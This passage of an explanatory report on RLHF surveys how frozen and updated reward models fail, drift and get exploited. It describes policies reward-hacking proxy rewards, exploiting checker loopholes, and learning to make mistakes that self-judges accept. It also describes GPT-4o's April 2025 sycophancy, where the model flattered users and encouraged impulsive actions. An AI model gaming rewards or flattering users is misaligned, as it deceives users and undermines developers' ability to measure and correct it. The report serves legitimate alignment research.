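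KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of danger. Reinforcement learning produces much more of it than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports what may be an example. In a training run on legal questions, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007. Training logs for this kind of algorithm often average the divergence over the fragments of text in an answer. If this log did, the divergence for a whole answer would be hundreds of times larger and less surprising. A larger test of 320 questions after the full run confirmed the decline, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer,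 with more citations and legal jargon.

A penalty also protects less if the reference policy is updated during training. In the first stage of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how far the policy moved between updates, but not how far it moved from the original policy in total. This is less risky when a program checks the answers, as one did for R1's reasoning problems, than when a frozen reward model scores them.

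Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, argue that ordinary KL penalties restrict the policy too much because they constrain the probability of each fragment of text. They instead measure how unusual an answer looks in the reward model's internal representation, compared with answers from the policy before reinforcement learning. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking were extreme outliers. Developers can track the share of outliers during training and stop when it climbs. An answer that is good in a new way might also look unusual, so a rising share is a reason to inspect the answers before concluding that they are bad.

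### Averaging several reward models

Another safeguard is to train several reward models separately and average their scores, which is called an ensemble. McKinney and colleagues tested this in a small world with two rooms, where an agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, so the reward models had little data about it, and single models sometimes gave parts of it very high scores by accident. New agents trained on a single model performed erratically, and many earned almost nothing. With ensembles of five, every new agent did at least as well as the original one. The ensemble made almost no difference to the original agents because they rarely went where the errors were.

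Averaging works here because the models' accidental errors differ. If one model out of five overrates a place by 5 points and the other four are right, the average is only 1 point too high, and a truly rewarding place can still score highest. But if the raters' data led all five to overrate long answers by 5 points, the average would also be 5 points too high. Miao and colleagues cite two studies in which ensembles reduced reward hacking in language models. One of them, by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that ensembles don't eliminate it.

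### Keeping the run short

The simplest way to limit the harm from a frozen reward model is to use it briefly. DeepSeek-R1's second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400. It had trained its helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers, balanced for length so that the model wouldn't favour longer ones. Even so, DeepSeek found that more steps with this kind of reward could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score rose while performance on competitive programming problems fell. Using the reward late and briefly let the company improve the style and helpfulness of a model that had already learned to reason, while leaving less time for the policy to exploit the reward model's flaws.

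No fixed number of steps is safe for every policy. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained eight language models on a task whose automatic checker had a known loophole, and only two learned to exploit it. When the team fine-tuned models beforehand on data that included examples of the exploit, most began using it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and some eventually used it in more than 80% of their answers. Llama 3.1 8B still almost never did. The reward here was a program, so the timing may differ for learned reward models. The next section describes Cooper, a study in which training on a static learned reward model collapsed.

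Developers also cannot tell from the starting policy how long they can safely train against a frozen reward model. *SimHack* (2026) found that the same starting policy can begin reward hacking at very different times under different training recipes, and that a policy that rarely hacks at first may discover an exploit during training and quickly start using it more often. A run length that was safe with one recipe may therefore be too long with another, even if the frozen reward model and the starting policy are the same.

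## What does updating the reward model gain?

An updated reward model can lower the score of an exploit that a frozen one would keep rewarding. In most experiments comparing the two, updating lets the policy train longer before quality falls, and the policy ends up better. The gain depends mainly on what new information each update adds. Some methods collect fresh judgements of the policy's latest answers, while others reweight old judgements, check answers with a program or train the reward model on its own scores.

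### Refitting in rounds

Anthropic began updating its reward models in 2022. Its early models were unreliable for high-scoring answers, apparently because they had learned from few comparisons of good answers. Collecting comparisons of a better policy's answers added more of these. Anthropic restarted the policy from its imitation-trained version each time it updated the reward model. In 2023, Meta ran five rounds of RLHF on Llama 2, collecting comparisons of the newest version's answers. But companies change many things between rounds, so we can't tell from a product's improvement how much the updated reward model contributed.

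In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied the process in a small simulation. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human raters. The team ran four rounds, each with three steps:

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model picks the better one.
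2. A new reward model, starting from the same checkpoint every time, learns from these comparisons and sometimes from older ones.
3. A policy trains on the new reward model for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001).

With such a weak penalty, policies moved far from their starting point. In the first round, their gold scores fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original policy kept positive scores even at that divergence, whichever comparisons their reward models were trained on.

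Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Much of that advantage probably comes from having more data, because by the fourth round the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons to learn from. Fixed-size samples that mixed old and new comparisons did only slightly better than the latest 1,000 alone.

More data can't explain the whole improvement, though. A fourth-round reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons had no more data than a first-round model, yet policies trained with it didn't collapse. Comparisons of a trained policy's answers therefore seem more useful than the same number of comparisons of the starting policy's answers. In the answer-length example, a reward model fitted only to recent comparisons misled a policy that started again from short answers. Nothing that drastic happened here, perhaps because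 a language model's answers vary more than the answers in that example, which came in only two lengths.

The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Average scores understated the problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of scores from the reward model and the gold model, the mismatch grew again at high KL divergences in every round.

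Storing the old reward models and averaging their scores was a poor substitute for pooling the data when the models had 70 million parameters. With 160 million parameters, averaging came close to pooling by the fourth round, and so did using the lowest score from any model.

It isn't clear whether such a process ever settles. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if refitting it after a policy has trained on it gives back the same model. The curve 4x − x² from the answer-length example is stable because the policy settles at length 2, and comparisons of lengths 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same curve. A proof that repeated refitting converges on a stable model assumes that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs, but reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this.

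*Reward Engine* (2026) applies a similar schedule to AI agents that use tools. It tests the reward against counterexamples, accepts a repair only after rerunning the accumulated cases, and then freezes the reward while it is in use. Rerunning old cases, like pooling old comparisons, helps keep new updates from undoing earlier ones.

### Where should the next policy start?

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, restarting from the original policy in every round was the most reliable choice. Continuing from the last policy preserves its earlier training, but also any faults it has learned. Continued policies overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Restarted policies improved in every round when their reward models used the same kind of sampled data.

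A better reward model is of little use if the policy no longer produces better answers for it to reward. Wolf and colleagues found that prolonged optimisation had made the policy's answers less varied. Reinforcement learning will soon find a good answer that the policy writes once in 10 attempts and make it more common, but it may never sample one that the policy writes only once in 100,000. The variation that remains in an adult finch's song may protect him from this problem.

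The team also tried starting each policy partway between the previous policy's starting and final parameters. This gave steady improvement, particularly with the larger reward models, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. Restarting has a drawback too, because it limits each policy to the progress it can make in a single run.

The Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained with online updating recovered from temporary drops in performance, which is one argument for updating the reward model more often than once per round.

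### Giving old comparisons new weights

New judgements are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model on the original comparisons and give each pair a new weight. In its basic form, the weight is

w = [π(A)/π₁(A)] × [π(B)/π₁(B)],

where A and B are the two answers, π is the current policy and π₁ is the starting policy. If A has become three times as likely and B half as likely, the pair counts 1.5 times. If both have become three times as likely, it counts nine times. The refitted model should then be most accurate for the kinds of answers that the policy now writes. The only new information is the policy's own probabilities, which show where accuracy matters but not which answers people would prefer.

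Ackermann and colleagues trained the policy on 100,000 samples between refits of the reward model. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, they measured how often a gold reward model scored the policy's summary higher than a reference summary. Ordinary RLHF won 62.9% of the time. Their method won 71.4% with two stages and 73.6% with three, averaged over three random seeds. It also beat ordinary RLHF for larger policies and on a chatbot task, where the gains were smaller.

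The new weights may not account for most of this gain. After each stage, the team also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In single-seed runs, they tried the new KL reference without the new weights.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 59.6% |
| Original reward model, new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
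| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

About two thirds of the total gain came from moving the KL reference, with no change to the reward model. The reweighting was also very mild. Probability ratios for whole answers can be enormous, so the team raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating the fit. Even a pair that had become 10⁴³ times as likely would then count only about 10% more. I would treat the experiment as good evidence for the combined method but weak evidence for reweighting.

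Updating the reward model too often may also hurt. Ackermann and colleagues got worse results when they refitted it after every 25,000 or 50,000 samples than after every 100,000. They reset the critic with each new reward model, and think its estimates were poor until it had relearned to predict the scores. An update that makes the reward model more accurate can therefore slow the policy's learning for a while.

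### Letting a program check the answers

For some tasks, a program can provide fresh labels at every training step. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, used one to train a reward model and a policy together on mathematics problems. Their reward model sees a problem, its reference answer and the policy's solution. At each step:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model scores them.
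2. A rule-based checker finds a solution whose final answer matches the reference.
3. A second language model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and tries again if the checker accepts the result.
4. The policy trains on the scores, and the reward model learns to score the correct solution above the spoiled one.

The updates rely on an outside signal from the checker, whose rules stay the same as the policy and the reward model change. The reward model therefore can't simply learn to reward the policy's wrong answers.

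The checker is more reliable when it accepts a solution than when it rejects one. On one benchmark, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct, but so were 204 of the solutions it rejected, or 28% of its rejections, because it often can't extract an answer written in an unexpected format. Hong and colleagues therefore use it to choose the correct examples and use the reward model to score everything else. They also rely on its rejections to confirm that the spoiled solutions are wrong, but the risk of error is smaller there because the second model has deliberately changed the answer.

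Hong and colleagues compared this method with training on the same reward model kept fixed. With the fixed model, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1, the maximum. The decline seems to have continued, because the run's final accuracy was 29.7%. When the reward model kept updating, the average reward stayed near 0.5 and final accuracy was 58.05%.

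So updating prevented a collapse, but it added little to what the checker could do alone. A policy trained directly on the checker's verdicts averaged 57.48% across five benchmarks, compared with 58.02% for co-training. Co-training improved a second policy by about half a point too. Differences this small could be due to chance. When a program can check a task's answers, the practical choice may be between an updated reward model and no reward model.

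The reward model's accuracy on a separate test stayed near 89.7% throughout co-training, compared with 89.4% for the version that failed when frozen. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore have shown almost no difference between a reward model that the policy could exploit and one that stayed reliable. The updates probably corrected the reward model's mistakes on the policy's own solutions, which weren't in the test.

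### From checked answers to unchecked judgements

A checker's verdict on a final answer doesn't show which step of a solution went wrong. PRIME, short for Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards, uses these verdicts to train a model that scores each step. It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which defines the reward for a solution y as

r(y) = β log[π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)].

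Here π_θ is a language model trained to give correct solutions a high reward, and π_ref is a reference model. The probability a language model assigns to a solution is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each fragment of text. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so each fragment gets its own share of the reward.

Suppose the three steps of a solution contribute 0.5, 0.4 and −1.2. The total is −0.3, which the logistic function converts into a 43% chance that the solution is correct. If the checker finds the answer wrong, training lowers the total. Over many solutions, the model can learn which kinds of steps tend to lead to wrong answers. In the 2024 experiments, this approach beat a strong alternative using less than 1/38 as much training data, and adding labels for individual steps did not improve it further.

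PRIME updates the step-scoring model while the policy trains. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it first grades a batch of solutions with the checker. It then keeps the problems that the policy solves only some of the time, and updates the step-scoring model on those grades. The checker constrains only the total score for each solution. The model estimates each step's share of that total, and nothing outside the model verifies those estimates directly.

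Moonshot AI extended the use of checked answers when it trained its Kimi K2 model in 2025. K2's "critic" compares answers against written criteria, so it is a reward model in this report's terms. Moonshot kept refining the critic on K2's latest answers to problems that a program could check, then used it to judge tasks with no checkable answer, such as creative writing. The program's checks add new information about mathematics and code, but whether they improve the critic's judgements of writing depends on how well what it learns from them transfers.

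### Comparing new outputs with old critiques

Human judgements can also supply fresh training signals without new human work, provided they apply beyond the answers people originally saw. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how, using a policy that is itself a judge. The policy reads two answers, writes a critique and chooses the better one. With only two options, it can often choose correctly for bad reasons. Among several leading models, 20% to 30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques.

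Wang and colleagues therefore reward the judge both for choosing the right answer and for making the same main points as a human critic. Another language model measures the overlap between the two critiques. Only part of their data includes human critiques, so they train a helper reward model to predict the overlap score where there is no human critique. At every training step, they first refit the helper on the judge's newest critiques of answers that humans had also critiqued, then use it to score the judge's critiques of the other answers.

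This experiment compares freezing and updating directly. A helper trained once and then frozen started out about as accurate as the updated one, but became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed. The updated helper stayed accurate, and judges trained with it did consistently better across several benchmarks. They did about as well as judges trained with human critiques for all the data, although the team notes that this may not hold for unfamiliar kinds of data. The full method, including the comparisons with human critiques, made each training step take 26% longer with a 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% longer with a 32-billion-parameter one.

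The human critiques never changed. They can be reused somewhat like a tutor's song, which a young finch can compare with any number of later attempts. A recorded preference between two answers is less reusable because it gives no direct information about a third.

### Updating without outside labels

Refitting a whole reward model at every step takes a lot of computing power. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that avoids most of this computation by freezing the reward model's main network and updating only a small part that produces the score. R2M also gives this part the policy's hidden states, the numbers that the policy computes internally as it processes an answer. These hidden states are related to human preferences, since in the deeper layers they tend to be more similar for two answers with the same preference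 label than for two with different labels.

After each policy update, R2M trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each prompt over the lowest-scoring one. A second term in the training objective spreads the scores apart, because a policy's answers become more alike during training and their scores bunch together. The hidden states add new information about the policy, but the labels come from the reward model's own scores, and no person or program checks which answer is better.

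Huang and colleagues compared R2M with a frozen reward model and with a simpler method that updates the scoring part on its own labels but ignores the hidden states. The table gives length-adjusted win rates for an 8-billion-parameter chat model and win rates for a smaller summarisation model.

| Reward model | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Updated on its own labels | 31.0% | 66.9% |
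| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

R2M did best on both tasks. Replacing the hidden states with random noise reduced its chat win rate to 25.4%, so their content matters. R2M's accuracy on held-out preferences also rose, from 72.3% with the original frozen model to 78.6%.

The middle row shows that updating does not always help. The simpler method improved chat but produced much worse summaries than a frozen model did. R2M seems able to sharpen distinctions that the reward model already gets mostly right. But if the model ranks a bad answer first, the next update reinforces that mistake. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also updates a reward model from its own scores, so it carries the same risk.

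### Asking raters throughout training

The most direct way to keep a reward model current is to go on asking raters about the policy's latest answers. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested this with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google and up to 200,000 prompts. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had learned from real human feedback, simulated the raters. The team compared four schedules:

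- **Offline:** collect every comparison from the starting policy, fit the reward model once and then train the policy on it.
- **Periodic:** after every 25,600 comparisons, refit the reward model on all the data so far and retrain the policy from its starting point.
- **Online:** after every 64 comparisons, adjust the reward model and then the policy, without restarting either.
- **Online with chosen questions:** do the same, but ask raters about the pairs that should be most informative.

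The last method chooses which answers raters compare by using 100 small scoring networks that share one large model. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the algorithm picks the pair on which the networks' predictions differ most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most useful was "positive" and "Neutral.", because a rater's choice would resolve a difference between the networks' predictions.

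All three alternatives did much better than offline training. With chosen questions, the policy needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what offline training achieved with 200,000. That tenfold reduction comes from updating and choosing questions together, so we can't credit all of it to updating. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold reduction at one million comparisons, but they get that figure by extending their fitted curves far beyond the data.

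Aouad and colleagues' limit on what more comparisons can add applies only to comparisons collected in advance, so these results don't contradict it. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the raters' choices, without a reward model, but the results weren't competitive.

Earlier online algorithms improved at first and then collapsed, even though new comparisons kept arriving. Asghari and colleagues fixed this by changing how the policy learns from the reward model. For each pair of answers, the signal for one answer is the predicted probability that it beats the other, minus a half. If the probability is 0.7, the better answer gets +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. The team then adds a small positive constant, called an affirmative nudge, to both signals. With a nudge of 0.05 (a made-up value), the signals become +0.25 and −0.15.

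Asghari and colleagues don't explain why the collapse occurs, but the fix suggests a possible reason. A negative signal makes an answer less likely without specifying what should replace it. Over many updates, probability could shift towards answers that no rater has compared. The nudge would counteract this shift because of how the policy writes answers for comparison, choosing each fragment of text from only its five most likely options. On such answers, the nudge tends to raise the combined probability of those five. If the policy instead sampled from its full distribution and trained on every answer equally, a constant nudge would have no average effect. No experiment has tested this explanation.

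Going back to an earlier version of the policy could also avoid the collapse, and making smaller updates could delay it, but both gave worse results than the nudge. Fresh judgements can correct a reward model's errors, but they don't make the policy's learning rule stable.

### Comparing the gains

The table lists the methods whose gains these experiments measured. The tasks and baselines differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods. Apart from Cooper's checker and the human critiques, the ground truth came from models, so most of these gains still need testing with people, whose judgements may change.

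| Method | Update interval | Source of truth | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated RLHF, studied by Wolf and colleagues | Each round of 6,000 policy steps | Gold model's choices between the latest answers | Gold scores stayed positive beyond a KL divergence of 200; little improvement after round three |
| Reweighting, by Ackermann and colleagues | Every 100,000 training samples | Original comparisons | Win rate rose from 62.9% to 73.6%, partly from moving the KL reference |
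| Cooper, by Hong and colleagues | Every training step | Rule-based answer checker | Prevented a collapse; 0.54 points better than the checker alone |
| Updated critique scorer, by Wang and colleagues | Every training step | Existing human critiques | Consistently better than a frozen scorer |
| R2M, by Huang and colleagues | Every training step | None outside the reward model | Chat win rate rose from 28.4% to 34.5% |
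| Online RLHF with chosen questions, by Asghari and colleagues | Every 64 comparisons | Simulated raters | Matched offline training with less than a tenth of the comparisons |

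## How can an updated reward model drift?

Without good new information, an update can make the reward model worse. It can reinforce the model's own mistakes, overwrite distinctions the model learned earlier, or pass on a change in how people rate answers. It can also change what a given score means, which makes a decline in quality harder to notice.

Few studies measure drift over many rounds. Most cover three to five rounds, or several hundred steps of one training run, and get feedback from a model or an answer key instead of people. They show how drift can start, but not how far a reward model drifts when a company refits it for years.

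### Learning from its own verdicts

The simplest way for a model to supply its own reward is majority vote. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter language model solve each mathematics problem 32 times, treated the most common final answer as correct, and rewarded the solutions that agreed with it. The vote replaces the reward model and changes with the policy, so the reward keeps updating without any outside information.

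At first, rewarding the model for agreeing with itself roughly doubled its average accuracy on three held-out competition tests, almost as fast as training on the true answers did. But on the largest set of training problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

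Because the majority vote changes with the policy, a policy that answers 7 to every problem makes 7 the majority answer and earns full reward. Shafayat and colleagues also trained on stored majority answers from the original model. Always answering 7 then earns reward only on problems whose stored answer is 7. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as the updated vote had at its best. Freezing was the better choice here, even though the stored answers included the original model's mistakes.

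Other models fail in similar ways. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested rewards based on majority votes and on the model's own confidence. Under prolonged training, only a model specialised in mathematics and trained with majority votes stayed stable. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that a model's answers came to agree with one another faster when it trained on votes than on true answers, but the extra agreement didn't make it more accurate.

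When a model judges its answers one at a time, the failure can be harder to see. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model answer school mathematics problems, accept or reject its own answers, and then train to prefer the accepted ones. The answer format suppressed written reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Over two rounds, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy, measured against a hidden answer key, stayed at about 20%. In five-round runs, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy didn't improve significantly.

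If a is the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects, then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am.

The gap can't exceed 1 − a, where a is the model's accuracy. At 20% accuracy, the limit was 80 percentage points, and Zhou measured a gap of 74. When the same model could reason at length and started at 84% accuracy, the limit was 16 points and the measured gap was 9. Self-judging is therefore riskiest on tasks the model usually gets wrong, which are often where developers most want it to improve.

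Most of this inflation came from changes in the answers, not in the judge. When Zhou kept the original judge fixed, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. The policy had learned to make more convincing mistakes, and updating the judge alongside it did not prevent this. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the new mistakes, and a panel of three still accepted 55% of them when acceptance required a unanimous vote. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) likewise found that a jury of judges keeps a weakness its members share, and that a slight tendency in a judge can become consistent behavior in the model it trains. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang and colleagues use the term co-adaptation for this pattern, in which the evaluator and the policy adjust to each other and often end up sharing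 blind spots.

Self-training doesn't always lead to inflation. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a different policy, two of five runs showed none. The result also depends on how the reward model is updated. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang and colleagues updated a reward model on its own scores and compared ways of deciding which answers to treat as good or bad.

| How the update separated good answers from bad | Average accuracy on six tests |
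|---|---|
| No update | 76.0% |
| Highest-scoring answer against the lowest | 76.1% |
| Above or below the group's average score | 68.6% |
| Above or below a learned estimate of the expected score | 77.3% |

One likely reason for the drop in the third row is that a group almost always has some answers below its own average, even when all of them are good. The learned estimate can place every answer in a group on the same side, and the method then discards that group. A new policy trained on the finished reward model did about as well as one trained alongside it, so the reward model wasn't useful only to the policy it was trained with. However, the experiments used small models and relied on automatic benchmarks instead of human judgements.

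The most dependable remedy is a check from outside the training loop. When Zhou rewarded answers that matched the key, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's acceptance rate no longer outpaced it. For tasks without a key, Zhou made the judge write down its own answer before assessing the policy's. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when Zhou only told it to recompute the solution. But the judge has to be able to solve the problem. On programming tasks, committing to an answer first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse. The method also needs final answers that a program can match, so it can't be used for essays.

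Other remedies slow the loop. *ConsistRM* (2026) averages a reward model's labels over past rounds, so one bad round has less influence. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that safeguards for majority voting can reduce self-confirmation but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers. Shafayat and colleagues found that correct answers to 1% of the training problems, about 170, were enough to show when to stop training. Stopping then preserves the gains made so far, but further progress needs a better reward.

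### Forgetting earlier judgements

Refitting a reward model on a few new comparisons can erase what it learned from the old ones. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk et al., 2025) used 200 comparisons to teach a simulated robot arm that could already close a drawer to do so from the right. A reward model refitted on only these comparisons gave high scores to a narrow range of movements. A robot trained on it might stay on the correct side but push the table instead of the drawer.

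In another task, the robot had to press a button in a new preferred style. The table shows the robot's average reward for the original task and for the new style after 200 new comparisons (higher is better).

| How the reward model changed | Original task | New style |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted on new comparisons only | 210 | −22 |
| Refitted on old and new comparisons | 1,035 | −5 |
| Original frozen, small correction added | 1,044 | −13 |

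Forgetting the old task also made the robot worse at the new style, probably because it has to reach the button before it can press it in that style. The two better methods did about equally well on the original task, given how much results varied between runs.

The last row shows Marta and colleagues' own method, which leaves every original parameter unchanged and adds a correction built from two thin matrices. For a layer of 256 by 256 connections, the original has 65,536 parameters and the correction has 8,192. Developers can remove the correction to recover the original reward model exactly. On a real four-legged robot learning to follow a person on one side, this method succeeded in 65% of 20 trials, compared with 10% for ordinary refitting. But a correction this small may not be enough if people's preferences change a lot.

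The more common remedy is to pool old and new comparisons, which worked best in Wolf and colleagues' simulation. There is good evidence that replaying old data prevents forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a very small model completely forgot each earlier task as it learned the next, but forgot nothing when it also trained on examples of the old tasks that it had generated itself. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026), the reward-predicting part of an agent trained with replay kept essentially all its ability to tell success from failure on earlier tasks, although the researchers had predicted it would forget. The agent's policy did forget. But replay may not prevent temporary losses. In *COPR* (2024), a language model learned three sets of preferences in turn while replaying 5% of the old data, and its performance still dipped a little at each switch.

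Old data can also preserve judgements that developers now want to change. *HPSv3++* (2026) updates a reward model for image generators. Its training method compares the parameter changes computed from old and new data, then removes any part of the new change that conflicts with the old one. Suppose the old data give a change of (1, 0) and the new data give (−2, 3). The −2 would undo some of the old learning, so the method applies (0, 3). Accuracy rose from about 67% to 75% on one test of newer images and to 80% on another, while accuracy on the older test fell only from 77.6% to 76.5%. But if the old labels were wrong, the −2 would be a needed correction, and the method would block it.

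### When the human signal changes

Few published studies measure how raters change over successive rounds of RLHF, so the effects of a change are easier to work out than how often it happens.

Suppose tired raters choose at random 30% of the time and otherwise judge as before. An answer with a 3-point lead would then win 82% of comparisons instead of 95%, and a reward model fitted to these choices would give it a lead of only about 1.5 points. The scores move closer together, but the better answer still ranks higher. The outcome is worse if tired raters take a shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer, because the reward model then learns to score longer answers higher and the ranking can change.

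Revised instructions can have a similar effect. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) tested this on language models that judge answers by a written rubric. Some revised rubrics preserved a judge's agreement with a benchmark but shifted its preferences on other kinds of tasks, and policies trained on its judgements learned the shifted preferences. Standard countermeasures reduced the problem but did not reliably remove it. This is only indirect evidence about human raters, who may respond differently to new wording.

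Developers can check for both problems by mixing some old pairs into each new batch of comparisons. The answers in those pairs haven't changed, so if raters choose differently by more than chance, the raters or their instructions must have changed. The check doesn't show whether the new choices are worse, because people may have changed their minds for good reasons.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

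In the best-known case of a changed human signal, the change was a new source of feedback. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

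In a longer account published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The overall reward can shift towards flattery even if no existing reward model changes. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a flattering answer scores 1 point less than an honest one on the primary signal but 2 points more on user ratings. If user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, flattery's overall advantage is 2w − (1 − w), or 3w − 1. Training therefore starts to favour flattery over honesty once w exceeds one third.

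Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the sycophancy the user ratings caused. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed once they were combined. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, but it doesn't report retraining the model without them in either account. It also doesn't say there whether it had refitted its primary reward model. The episode is therefore better evidence about changing the mix of rewards than about drift inside one reward model.

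OpenAI's checks before release failed to prevent the launch of a sycophantic model. Its offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. But that trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up data as the new reward, so it was unlikely to reveal a bias in those data. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because the ways it can fail are poorly understood.

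OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was quick because the problem was obvious and the last good version was only days old. Rollback works less well against slow drift, where no single version is clearly the last good one and going back a long way also discards real improvements.

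### A score whose meaning changes

An updated reward model can rank answers as well as before but score them on a different scale. *HPSv3++* measured the spread of scores among images made for the same prompt, before and after one update. For images from a recent generator, which the original reward model had never seen, the standard deviation doubled from 2.79 to 5.63. For images from an older generator that it already knew, the standard deviation only rose from 3.53 to 3.65. A 3-point lead therefore means something different after the update, and no single conversion factor would correct the scores for both generators.

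This affects training as well as record-keeping. Under the KL penalty described in the first section, when β = 3, a 3-point lead in score multiplies an answer's odds relative to another answer by 2.7. If an update increases that lead to 6 points, the odds are multiplied by 7.4 instead. Developers who leave β unchanged would then unintentionally optimise harder for reward. Some training algorithms avoid this by dividing the scores for each prompt by their spread.

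Developers can track the scale by scoring a fixed set of old outputs with every new reward model. This works only partly, since in the image results a set drawn only from the older generator would have shown a 3% change but not the doubling. It is safer to compare policies from different dates by having people, or one unchanged judge, choose between their outputs directly.

### Checking for drift, and why a fixed test ages

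Developers usually guard against drift by keeping a fixed set of human comparisons out of training. Combined with the other checks, this set can help tell apart the possible causes of a problem.

| What the checks show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The new reward model does worse on old pairs, but raters still choose as before | Forgetting |
| Raters choose differently on old pairs | A change in the raters, their instructions or the standard |
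| Scores for old outputs change, but their order doesn't | A change of scale |
| Scores for the latest outputs rise, but fresh human judgements don't | A shortcut that the reward model rewards |

The Cooper experiment showed that a fixed test set can't reveal the last of these, because it contains none of the policy's latest outputs. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a related problem, in which an unchanging judge agrees less with people because the cases it evaluates have changed. A test set can become outdated for the same reason.

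A test also becomes less reliable when a team keeps using it to choose between reward models. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a reward model, all with a true accuracy of 75%, on the same 200 comparisons. If their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 81% by luck. Choosing that version raises the test score without improving the reward model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a team that revised a code-quality judge over six rounds and had experts' labels for 54 code repositories. The judge came to fit the ten cases used for tuning instead of human judgement in general.

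Developers can keep the old test to catch forgetting and add a fresh sample of the policy's outputs in each round. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a frozen reward on a new policy's outputs. The researchers calibrated the reward on answers from four other models, froze it, and compared it with an answer key on all 25,600 answers the new policy wrote during training. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, so the reward held up as the policy changed. Open-ended answers have no key, so people have to judge each fresh sample. They should not be the same raters who label the training data, because the test would then miss those raters' biases.

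## Can the learner influence what it is rewarded for?

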